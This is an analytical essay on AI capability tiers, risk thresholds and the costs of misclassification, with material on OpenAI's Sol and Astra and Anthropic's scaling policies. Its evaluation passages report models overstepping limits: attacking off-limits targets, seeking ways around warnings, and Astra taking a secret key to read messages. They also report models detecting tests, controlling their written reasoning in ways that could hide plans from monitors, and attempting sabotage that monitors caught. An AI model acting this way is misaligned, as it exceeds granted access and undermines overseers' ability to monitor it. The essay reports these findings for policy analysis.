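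Other OpenAI documents give somewhat different figures for Sol. The launch page for Astra gives 48%, and the system card gives 55.4%, then 59.6% in a rerun on 22 September. Astra's figure is zero in all of them. The rerun also covered three other models rated High. The table combines the rerun's results with those from a test of how often each model refused when attackers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks.

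| Model | Cyber rating | Attempts on off-limits targets | Refusals of cyber misuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High | 19.7% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | 0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | High | 0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 0% | 91.5% |

On the off-limits test, four models with the same High rating range from 0% to almost 60%, and two of them score the same as the Critical model. The tier therefore doesn't separate models by this behaviour, and a model's generation predicts it much better. OpenAI changed how it trained the GPT-6 models, and a capability rating doesn't measure the effect of that training.

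Models can become more or less prone to misbehave as they become more capable, so this tendency needs to be measured separately from capability. According to an excerpt from the GPT-5.6 system card, those models were better at cyber tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic, by contrast, found Sonnet 5 less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models.

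### How far to trust the comparison

OpenAI designed both tests, and the refusal test favours newer models. Attacker programs wrote its requests to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score partly reflects how OpenAI chose the requests. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers, although half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Neither rate describes ordinary use, where most requests are harmless and further filters surround the model.

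The result for off-limits targets is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. In other tests, Astra still misbehaved, but less often than Sol. When a system warned the models that something was off limits, Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

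Astra did attack off-limits targets in one set of outside tests. AISI gave it difficult cyber challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing false identities to get malicious code into someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so AISI could not tell whether it would behave better in a real one.

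The opposite worry is that Astra behaves well because it detects signs of a test. The safety group Apollo Research found that 41% of Astra's samples at one setting mentioned being evaluated, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The system card reports a test of whether the models could control the form of their reasoning when instructed to, for example by avoiding certain words. In passages of about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Sol 16%. A model with this skill could in principle hide a bad plan. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its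 systems secretly, a sensitive monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning still caught nearly all the attempts. However, the system that alerts security staff sometimes failed to flag them as urgent.

The amount of undetected misbehaviour depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often monitors miss it. If a model misbehaved in 1% of tasks and monitors missed 10% of those cases, 1 task in 1,000 would go wrong unnoticed. If another model misbehaved in only 0.5% of tasks but monitors missed 30% of those cases, the figure would be 1.5 in 1,000. OpenAI's results don't allow this calculation for Sol and Astra, but they show why better behaviour in tests doesn't by itself make the Critical model safer.

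### Danger before and after safeguards

A tier describes the danger before most safeguards are in place. What users can do with the finished product depends on the safeguards the company then adds, and companies add more at higher tiers.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the order. On one set of requests for working exploits, the default version of Sol, the High model, completed 5%, while the default version of Astra, the Critical model, completed 2.4%. For vetted security professionals in the Daybreak Blue programme, the figures rose to 90% for Sol and 92% for Astra. An ordinary customer would therefore get slightly less of this kind of help from Astra than from Sol, while a vetted customer would get nearly all of it from either model, and better work from Astra.

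Anthropic's releases show the same thing within a single model. The company's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable for general use. In the previous generation, filters redirected cyber requests for Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although its underlying model was far better at writing exploits.

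Safeguards reverse the order if they reduce successful misuse by a larger factor than the stronger model increases the harm from each success. On OpenAI's misuse test, 41% of requests got past Sol's refusals, about 4.8 times the 8.5% that got past Astra's. If those rates held for real attackers, and they made equally many attempts on each model, Astra would be safer as long as each successful request did less than 4.8 times as much harm as one on Sol. Nobody has measured that harm ratio. It could well exceed 4.8 for a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser, though Astra's other filters would block some of the requests that its refusals missed.

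Safeguards can also fail completely, for instance if someone steals the model or the company switches them off for a test. As an invented example, suppose a higher-tier model could do 100 units of harm a year without safeguards and a lower-tier model could do 10. If safeguards stop 99% of the harm from the first and 80% from the second, the higher-tier model does 1 unit of harm in a normal year and the lower-tier model does 2. But if each model has a 2% chance per year of losing its safeguards for the whole year, the expected harm is about 3 units for the higher-tier model and 2.2 for the lower. The rare failures make the higher-tier model more dangerous overall, as the tiers predicted, but most years' records would not include such a failure.

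## What do misclassifications cost?

Upper tiers come with extra safeguards, so a model in the wrong tier gets too many or too few. A false positive puts a safe model in an upper tier, where restrictions cost money and block useful work for no benefit. A false negative leaves a dangerous model in a lower tier, without safeguards that would have prevented harm. How sure a company or regulator should be before restricting a model depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other.

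### The cut-off

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_FP the cost of restricting a safe model and C_FN the cost of missing a dangerous one. Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives a rule for any classifier whose two kinds of error have different costs. Applied here, the rule restricts a model when the probability that it is dangerous reaches the cost of restricting a safe model divided by the sum of the two error costs. If restricting a safe model costs 10 and missing a dangerous one costs 1,000, the cut-off is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. Waiting until a model is more likely dangerous than safe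 treats the two errors as equally costly.

The smoke-alarm rule, C/L, is the same rule in another form. C_FP is the cost of the response, C. C_FN is L − C, because a company that correctly restricts a dangerous model still pays for the response. C_FN therefore includes only the harm that the restriction would have prevented. If the safeguards would stop only half of that harm, C_FN falls to about 500 and the cut-off rises to about 2%.

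Each duty also has its own cut-off, the probability of harm above which it is worth imposing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that making developers register large models has little downside, while rules that block a release need careful cost-benefit analysis. Suppose either duty would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the model is harmful, but if it is harmless, registration causes a loss of 0.1 and blocking its release causes a loss of 200. Registration is then worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.01%, and blocking only when it is above about 17%. A tier that triggers both duties has a single boundary, which will be too high for registration, too low for blocking, or both.

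### When nobody can price the catastrophe

C_FN is very hard to estimate for an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Doctors have a similar problem when the harms of treating and not treating a patient are hard to measure on one scale. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability, p, and asking how large C_FN would have to be relative to C_FP to justify acting. It would have to be more than (1 − p)/p times C_FP.

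Nixon and colleagues give the example of a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing an infection with symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her when she needs it is at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting.

OpenAI faced this kind of choice in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. If the probability was, say, 5%, the controls were worthwhile as long as missing a Critical model was at least 19 times as bad as imposing them needlessly. Many people could agree that it was, even if they disagreed about how bad a catastrophe would be. At a probability of one in 10,000, missing one would have to be at least 9,999 times as bad, and people would find it much harder to agree.

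A rough range for C_FN can also be enough to decide whether to restrict a model. If C_FN lies between 1,000 and 100,000 and C_FP is 10, the cut-off lies between 0.01% and 1%. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous is above that whole range, so a more precise estimate of C_FN would not change the decision. But someone has to set an upper limit for C_FN, because without one the cut-off can fall towards zero and the rule restricts every model.

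The method still needs a probability, and experts can be bad at estimating one. Nixon and colleagues cite a study in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after a test result. Those practitioners worked with common diseases and well-studied tests, while AI assessors have to estimate the chance of uncommon harms using tests that are not well studied.

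### Why most flagged models may be safe

Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of safe ones (its specificity). The table shows the results of applying it to 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share the test gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Cleared | 5 | 760 | 99% |

Four out of five flagged models are safe because there were so many safe models to begin with. Of the models the test clears, 99% are safe, but this is less impressive than it looks, since 95% of all the models were safe before testing. The test makes 195 mistakes, while a regulator who declared every model safe would make only 50. Ling and Sheng point out that when the dangerous class is rare, a classifier designed to minimize errors will often label everything safe.

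The test looks much better if a needless restriction costs 10 and a missed danger costs 1,000. Declaring every model safe would then cost 50,000, and restricting every model would cost 9,500. Following the test costs 6,900, so it is worth using even though most of its alarms are false.

But if a missed danger counts as a loss of 10,000, the cut-off falls to 0.1%. The cleared models still have a 0.65% chance of being dangerous, so the rule requires restricting them too, and the test has no effect on the decision. A tier can therefore be informative about danger but useless as a trigger for restrictions, because the expected loss justifies restricting models on both sides of the boundary.

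When dangerous models are rare, a flag can also be too weak to act on. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a flagged model has about a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 1% cut-off for costs of 10 and 1,000. Failing a second, equally good test would raise that chance to 2%, provided that the two tests' errors were independent. This supports cheap duties after a first flag and expensive ones only after further examination. Two written biology quizzes would probably tend to misclassify the same models, though, so failing the second would raise the probability by less than this calculation suggests.

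### What a band throws away

A regulator could apply the cut-off directly to a probability or a test score. Putting models in bands first loses information. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, warn medical researchers that splitting a measurement into "high" and "low" at the median weakens a study as much as throwing away a third of its data. In a study of a liver disease, a statistical model that used patients' exact blood bilirubin levels explained 31% more of the variability than one that used only "high" and "low".

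Tiers lose more information when the cutoff is far from the middle, as it is for a tier meant for a few exceptional models. If capability follows a bell curve and harm rises in proportion to it, a cutoff at the median explains about 64% as much of the variation in harm as the full measurement does, while a cutoff that singles out the top 5% explains about 22% as much. But if harm jumps at the cutoff, the tier may lose very little.

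Altman and Royston say that the loss of information can be quite small when a continuous measure is split into four or five groups. They also warn against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most striking result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups. A regulator who placed a threshold just below the models involved in last year's incidents would be making that mistake.

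Bands can be reasonable when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a study of a coronary care unit, argues that a model using the full measurement can become unstable when there are few bad outcomes to learn from, and that cut-offs fixed in advance may be a sensible compromise. AI catastrophes are an extreme case because there are none to learn from, which is a good reason to distrust a precise formula for catastrophic risk. Developers can still publish the test scores behind a tier.

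### When a grid ranks risks backwards

Many organisations grade a risk's likelihood and severity separately, then combine the grades in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells carry labels such as "low" or "medium". Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that combining bands this way can give a smaller risk the higher rating.

Suppose, for example, that a yearly likelihood is "high" above 50% and a loss is "high" above $50 billion. On a grid with these thresholds, a risk is rated low if both are low and medium if only one is high.

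| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (low) | $35 billion (low) | Low | $14 billion |
| B | 5% (low) | $70 billion (high) | Medium | $3.5 billion |

The grid puts B first, although A's expected loss is four times as large. Among hazards whose two numbers add up to 75, as these do, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so following the grid would be worse than tossing a coin. Cox found that this can happen when more frequent harms tend to be less severe. AI harms roughly fit that pattern, since fraud is frequent but milder and pandemics are rare but severe. He also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

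Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on 12 infection risks from blood transfusions in Canada. More frequent infections tended to be milder, but the matrix still put the low and medium risks in the right order. A medium risk came out smaller than a low one only when they added hypothetical hazards based on the pattern in the real ones. However, the low band included risks that differed a thousandfold.

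They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them. Julian Talbot (2018), a defender of the method, says the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. These defences are fair for a chart used in a meeting, but much weaker for a legal tier, which triggers duties whether or not anyone has had the discussion.

Tiers based on capability alone use a single scale, so they can't reverse the order of the capabilities they measure, but they can still rank risks backwards because they leave out exposure. Adding bands for exposure would bring back Cox's problem, unless assessors multiplied the underlying numbers before sorting the results.

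### Work that filters block

Much of the burden of an upper tier comes from filters that block harmless requests. These false positives occur even when the model is in the right tier. If the model never belonged there, every blocked request is a loss with no offsetting benefit.

Security work suffers because defenders and attackers use the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from a contest in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often claim permission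 too.

The models in that analysis date from 2024, and OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-4o, Low for cybersecurity, so a model can produce such refusals without being in an upper tier. The problem has continued since then. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that when the company tried to analyse the July attack on its servers, commercial models blocked its requests because the requests contained the attackers' commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and still finished in hours what would usually take days. The company said its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

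Biologists faced a much broader block when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to a weaker model. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic, which is the cut-off rule in practice. In August it narrowed the filter, and the number of redirected biology requests fell by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The drop suggests that most of the blocked questions were harmless, though it doesn't show whether any dangerous ones now get through. As of September, Anthropic also charged users for requests that its biology filter stopped before the model had written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on the filter.

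More refusals do not always mean more protection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks in three versions, involving a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or similar high-risk target. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the riskiest version from the harmless one, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors and refused no more of the riskiest requests, so its extra refusals seem to have blocked harmless work.

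Other tests make the trade-off look milder. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and concluded that models can refuse more of the dangerous biology requests without refusing more of the harmless ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applied the same test to 13 models, and all of them answered at least 97% of the harmless questions. Beam, one of the strictest, refused 65% of the high-risk requests and still answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. The two benchmarks probably differ because *BioTIER* uses safe questions about sensitive topics, while Weidener and colleagues ask for detailed research plans. A filter that makes a model useless to a protein engineer may therefore have little effect on a student.

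### Compute and delay

OpenAI has put a figure on another cost. It estimates that its new monitoring system takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. The system covers two kinds of work:

- reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results) and evaluations, when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
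- all other use of Astra with tools

The 20% applies only to that work. If it made up 30% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI also says the added computing varies a lot by type of work.

Delay may have cost more. After the Hugging Face incident and the first signs of Astra's abilities, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. OpenAI also warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

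These costs indicate that a false positive at the Critical level would mean several weeks of delay and a fifth more computing on the monitored work, although OpenAI has strong evidence that Astra is dangerous and would not call it a false positive. That is expensive but bearable for a leading AI company, and far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the controls cost $1 billion in total and prevented a $200 billion loss, they would be worthwhile if the probability of that loss without them was above about 0.5%.

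### Dangerous systems under lighter rules

Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. This choice probably contributed to the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

The new rules still leave a gap in monitoring between the tiers. OpenAI requires the new monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, but for Sol only during reinforcement learning and evaluations, even though Sol behaved worse in OpenAI's test with off-limits targets. OpenAI can reply that Astra could do far more damage if it misbehaved, and the company has other monitoring for its internal coding agents. But it is less likely to notice if Sol tries something forbidden during ordinary office work.

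Other dangerous systems fall outside a scheme altogether, as Claude did for cyberattacks at the time of the espionage campaign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that systems trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests. Those scores would keep them out of any scheme that starts by screening for general ability.

Less capable models can also refuse harmful requests less often. Weidener and colleagues tested models on 15 requests so plainly harmful that any well-designed model should refuse them. GPT-5.5 refused every time, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 10.7% of the time, and Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. How much harm this gap could cause depends on how useful the answers were, which the test did not measure. A model that answers every request but has little biological knowledge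 may do no harm.

### Who pays for each mistake

Developers bear the expense of monitoring and delay, at least at first. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers lose work to false alarms, and they notice at once and complain. A missed danger largely harms people who never chose to use the model. Hugging Face suffered from both mistakes within days, when unguarded agents targeted it and filters then blocked the requests it made to defend itself.

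This split gives a developer a reason to set the cut-off too high. In the example with costs of 10 and 1,000, suppose the developer bears the full cost of a needless restriction but only 50 of the 1,000 from a missed danger, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Its own cut-off is then 10/60, or about 17%, while society's is 1%. A developer minimizing its own expected cost would therefore not restrict a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous.

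Officials may instead restrict too much, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for research that a filter prevented. If a regulator counts only a tenth of the harm from needless restrictions, its cut-off falls to 0.1%. Some of the blocked work could be defensive, so the harm it ignores could include attacks that this work would have stopped.

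## How do fixed boundaries change conduct?

A developer that suffers little of the harm when it misses a danger has a reason to restrict its models too little, most of all when a model is finished and customers are waiting. Publishing a threshold in advance is partly a way to resist that temptation, because the company decides what it will do before it knows which product this will delay. But once a boundary has consequences, the company also has a reason to keep its models just below it, interpret unclear results in its own favour, or move the boundary.

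### Promises made early

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made an early case for such advance commitments. METR thought widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

A specific promise makes a lapse easy to see. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. If it had only promised to test models "regularly", the three-day delay would not have counted as a lapse. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, because the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may well have been the right decision, but a deadline constrains a company less if the company can change it after missing it.

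Commitments also give staff something to work towards. Anthropic gives its biology filters as an example. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but the claim is plausible. The filters block some paying customers' requests, so Anthropic would have had good reasons to delay the filters without a requirement.

A public target can help even when no launch depends on it. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to improve its internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic chose the target and judged the result itself, but it had been only moderately confident of success.

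OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and GovAI counts eleven companies that have adopted such policies since the first one. Imitation explains only part of this, because governments also pressed for these policies at the Seoul summit in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way Anthropic puts pressure on other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

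### What the Critical rating changed at OpenAI

Astra provides the best evidence that a tier can change what a company does, but OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident at about the same time. The table groups the measures by what seems to have prompted them.

| Measure | Prompted by |
|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
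| Two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| Pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and evaluations | Possible Critical rating |
| Holding back the largest planned training run until 28 August | Probably both |

The split is approximate. In August, OpenAI presented the whole slowdown as a response to both events, but in September it linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, as did Fortune.

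OpenAI announced the Astra controls the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, which suggests that the rating influenced the decision. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident alone doesn't explain why Astra got stricter rules than Sol. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

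The first two rows show that a company can also act quickly without a threshold after something has gone wrong. The advantage of the threshold was that OpenAI tightened the controls on Astra before Astra caused a comparable incident.

Less than two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic had likewise restructured its policy shortly before it expected the higher levels to matter. Some revision at that point is natural, because people learn most about a rule when they have to apply it, but that is also when a company has the most to gain from weakening the rule.

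### Staying just below the line

Regulators in other fields have seen organisations adjust their size to avoid a duty. International banking rules give the largest banks a score for systemic importance, which is how much damage their failure would do to the financial system. A score from 130 to 229 adds 1 percentage point to a bank's capital requirement, and a score from 230 to 329 adds 1.5. A bank that lowers its score from 232 to 229 therefore needs half a percentage point less capital, or €2.5 billion less if it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets.

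The score has traditionally used year-end figures. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. Banks with more to gain cut back more. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, proposed using averages over the year instead.

In France, many duties have applied to firms once they reach 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a bulge of firms just below that size, with about two and a half times as many at 49 employees as at 50. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) later found a much smaller bulge in social security records than in tax filings, which suggests that many firms had under-reported their staff rather than stayed small.

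Regulators can also want organisations to stay below a threshold. US chemical security rules depended on how much of certain substances a site held. By 2013, the Department of Homeland Security had reported that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or modified their holdings. A site with less chlorine is usually less dangerous, though more frequent deliveries could shift some of the danger to the roads. Avoiding a threshold does the most harm when an organisation can lower its measured value while the hazard stays the same.

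Training compute is vulnerable in this way, because a developer can use less of it and recover some of the lost ability through distillation or longer reasoning. Nobody seems to have published evidence that developers bunch below a compute threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B is just below the EU line, but it came out in 2024, before the duties applied. Bunching would also be hard to detect. The French studies had exact employee counts for thousands of firms, while outsiders have only rough compute estimates for a few dozen models and couldn't tell if a developer had stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10²⁵. Frontier companies have little reason to aim for just below the EU line, since their models use many times more compute than that.

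The closest documented case for a capability threshold concerns Anthropic's research threshold, which is a doubling of AI progress. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version also included a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

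Anthropic had also revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date the assessment applied to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

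This case differs from a bank shrinking in December because there is no evidence that Anthropic slowed its research or chose a measure to stay below 2. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 was far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and the public wording placed Anthropic below 2, where it had fewer duties.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

A company that writes its own thresholds can also change what happens when it crosses them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The February 2026 rewrite reduced several of the more demanding measures, including protection against theft by capable state hackers, to recommendations for the whole industry, though Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

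Anthropic's earlier promise was weaker than it sounded. GovAI points out that the first version already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay its most capable models in two situations. If Anthropic had a clear lead, with no competitor about to build a similar model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If there were strong evidence that every relevant competitor could make such an argument, Anthropic would match or exceed their protections before continuing.

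If even one close rival is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic fears this situation most, yet has kept the most discretion in it. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but if it went ahead, outsiders could not accuse it of breaking a promise.

Other companies' policies have similar features. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and that Google had added a provision allowing it to weigh how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Suppose that companies take turns releasing models and each accepts 10% more risk than the last. After ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times as high, although no company increased it by much. The Frontier Model Forum argues,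 however, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

### Is a weaker promise more honest?

GovAI researchers first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite but later viewed it more positively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and fall behind if it had to honour it. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. The researchers preferred the third option, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

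Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it. According to GovAI, he thinks that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely and that the strongest security standards are not currently possible. The company also argues that if declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model is below it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk.

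Later events give this argument some support. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic might have been less willing to declare this if doing so had meant an automatic pause. But it had other reasons to be candid, since it was about to sell shares to the public and made the declaration in its prospectus, five days after METR published its reviews.

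Crossing the threshold also required less of Anthropic than it once would have. Its plans at this level include keeping central records of all critical AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, all of which it had already published as goals. The industry recommendations go much further. For example, they call for a strong argument that even employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

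Critics see the flexibility as the problem. Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from advanced AI. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, points to an earlier retreat by Anthropic. The company's first policy promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a later version left this out. A pause is much less likely if nobody has budgeted for it. The researchers want companies to estimate the total risk they impose, including from dangers nobody has identified, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefit. Companies would then no longer rely on a list of thresholds, but the estimate would be at least as easy to manipulate as a threshold, since much of it would be guesswork.

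SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with commitments that others have already written. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

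The study also tracked revisions to two companies' frameworks. xAI dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google replaced a threshold for AI research that mentioned a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace with one that referred only to "historical rates". Neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic explained its changes better. It published its reasons for the February rewrite, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the thresholds changed since the previous report.

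California's law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company can hardly violate a statement that it "may" do something, so a cautious lawyer will prefer that wording. The fine is also very small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model, so a company that keeps an expensive promise probably does so mainly for its reputation, or because its leaders believe in the promise.

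Anthropic's reputation did suffer. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, but the organisers also cited the dropped pause commitments. The organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November the company nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This pause is narrower than the one in the old policy, which also covered development, and Amodei still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. Even so, it is evidence against the view that a company will hold back a product only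 if a rule forces it to. By dropping the rule, Anthropic mostly lost predictability. Rivals, customers and governments could not have known in October that the pause was coming, and they have less assurance that the company would do the same again.

### When "below the threshold" becomes "safe"

A model below a threshold may still be unsafe, but Collman and colleagues suggest that a company's wording can easily hide this. Where a company refers to models that "pose" a risk, Collman and colleagues insert "we assess to" before the verb, because the developer knows only what its tests found.

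Anthropic acted on the stronger reading in October 2024, when it dropped a commitment to protect models under ASL-2 security against distillation attacks, in which outsiders train their own model on another model's answers. It reasoned that these models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. The change was proportionate if the tests were right, but in the same month Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

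News reports can simplify further. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE summarised Anthropic's finding on the research threshold by saying that the speed-up "is not believed to be a risk". It then reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. A reader who stopped at the summary would have concluded that there was no risk, when the company had reported only that it was probably below the threshold.

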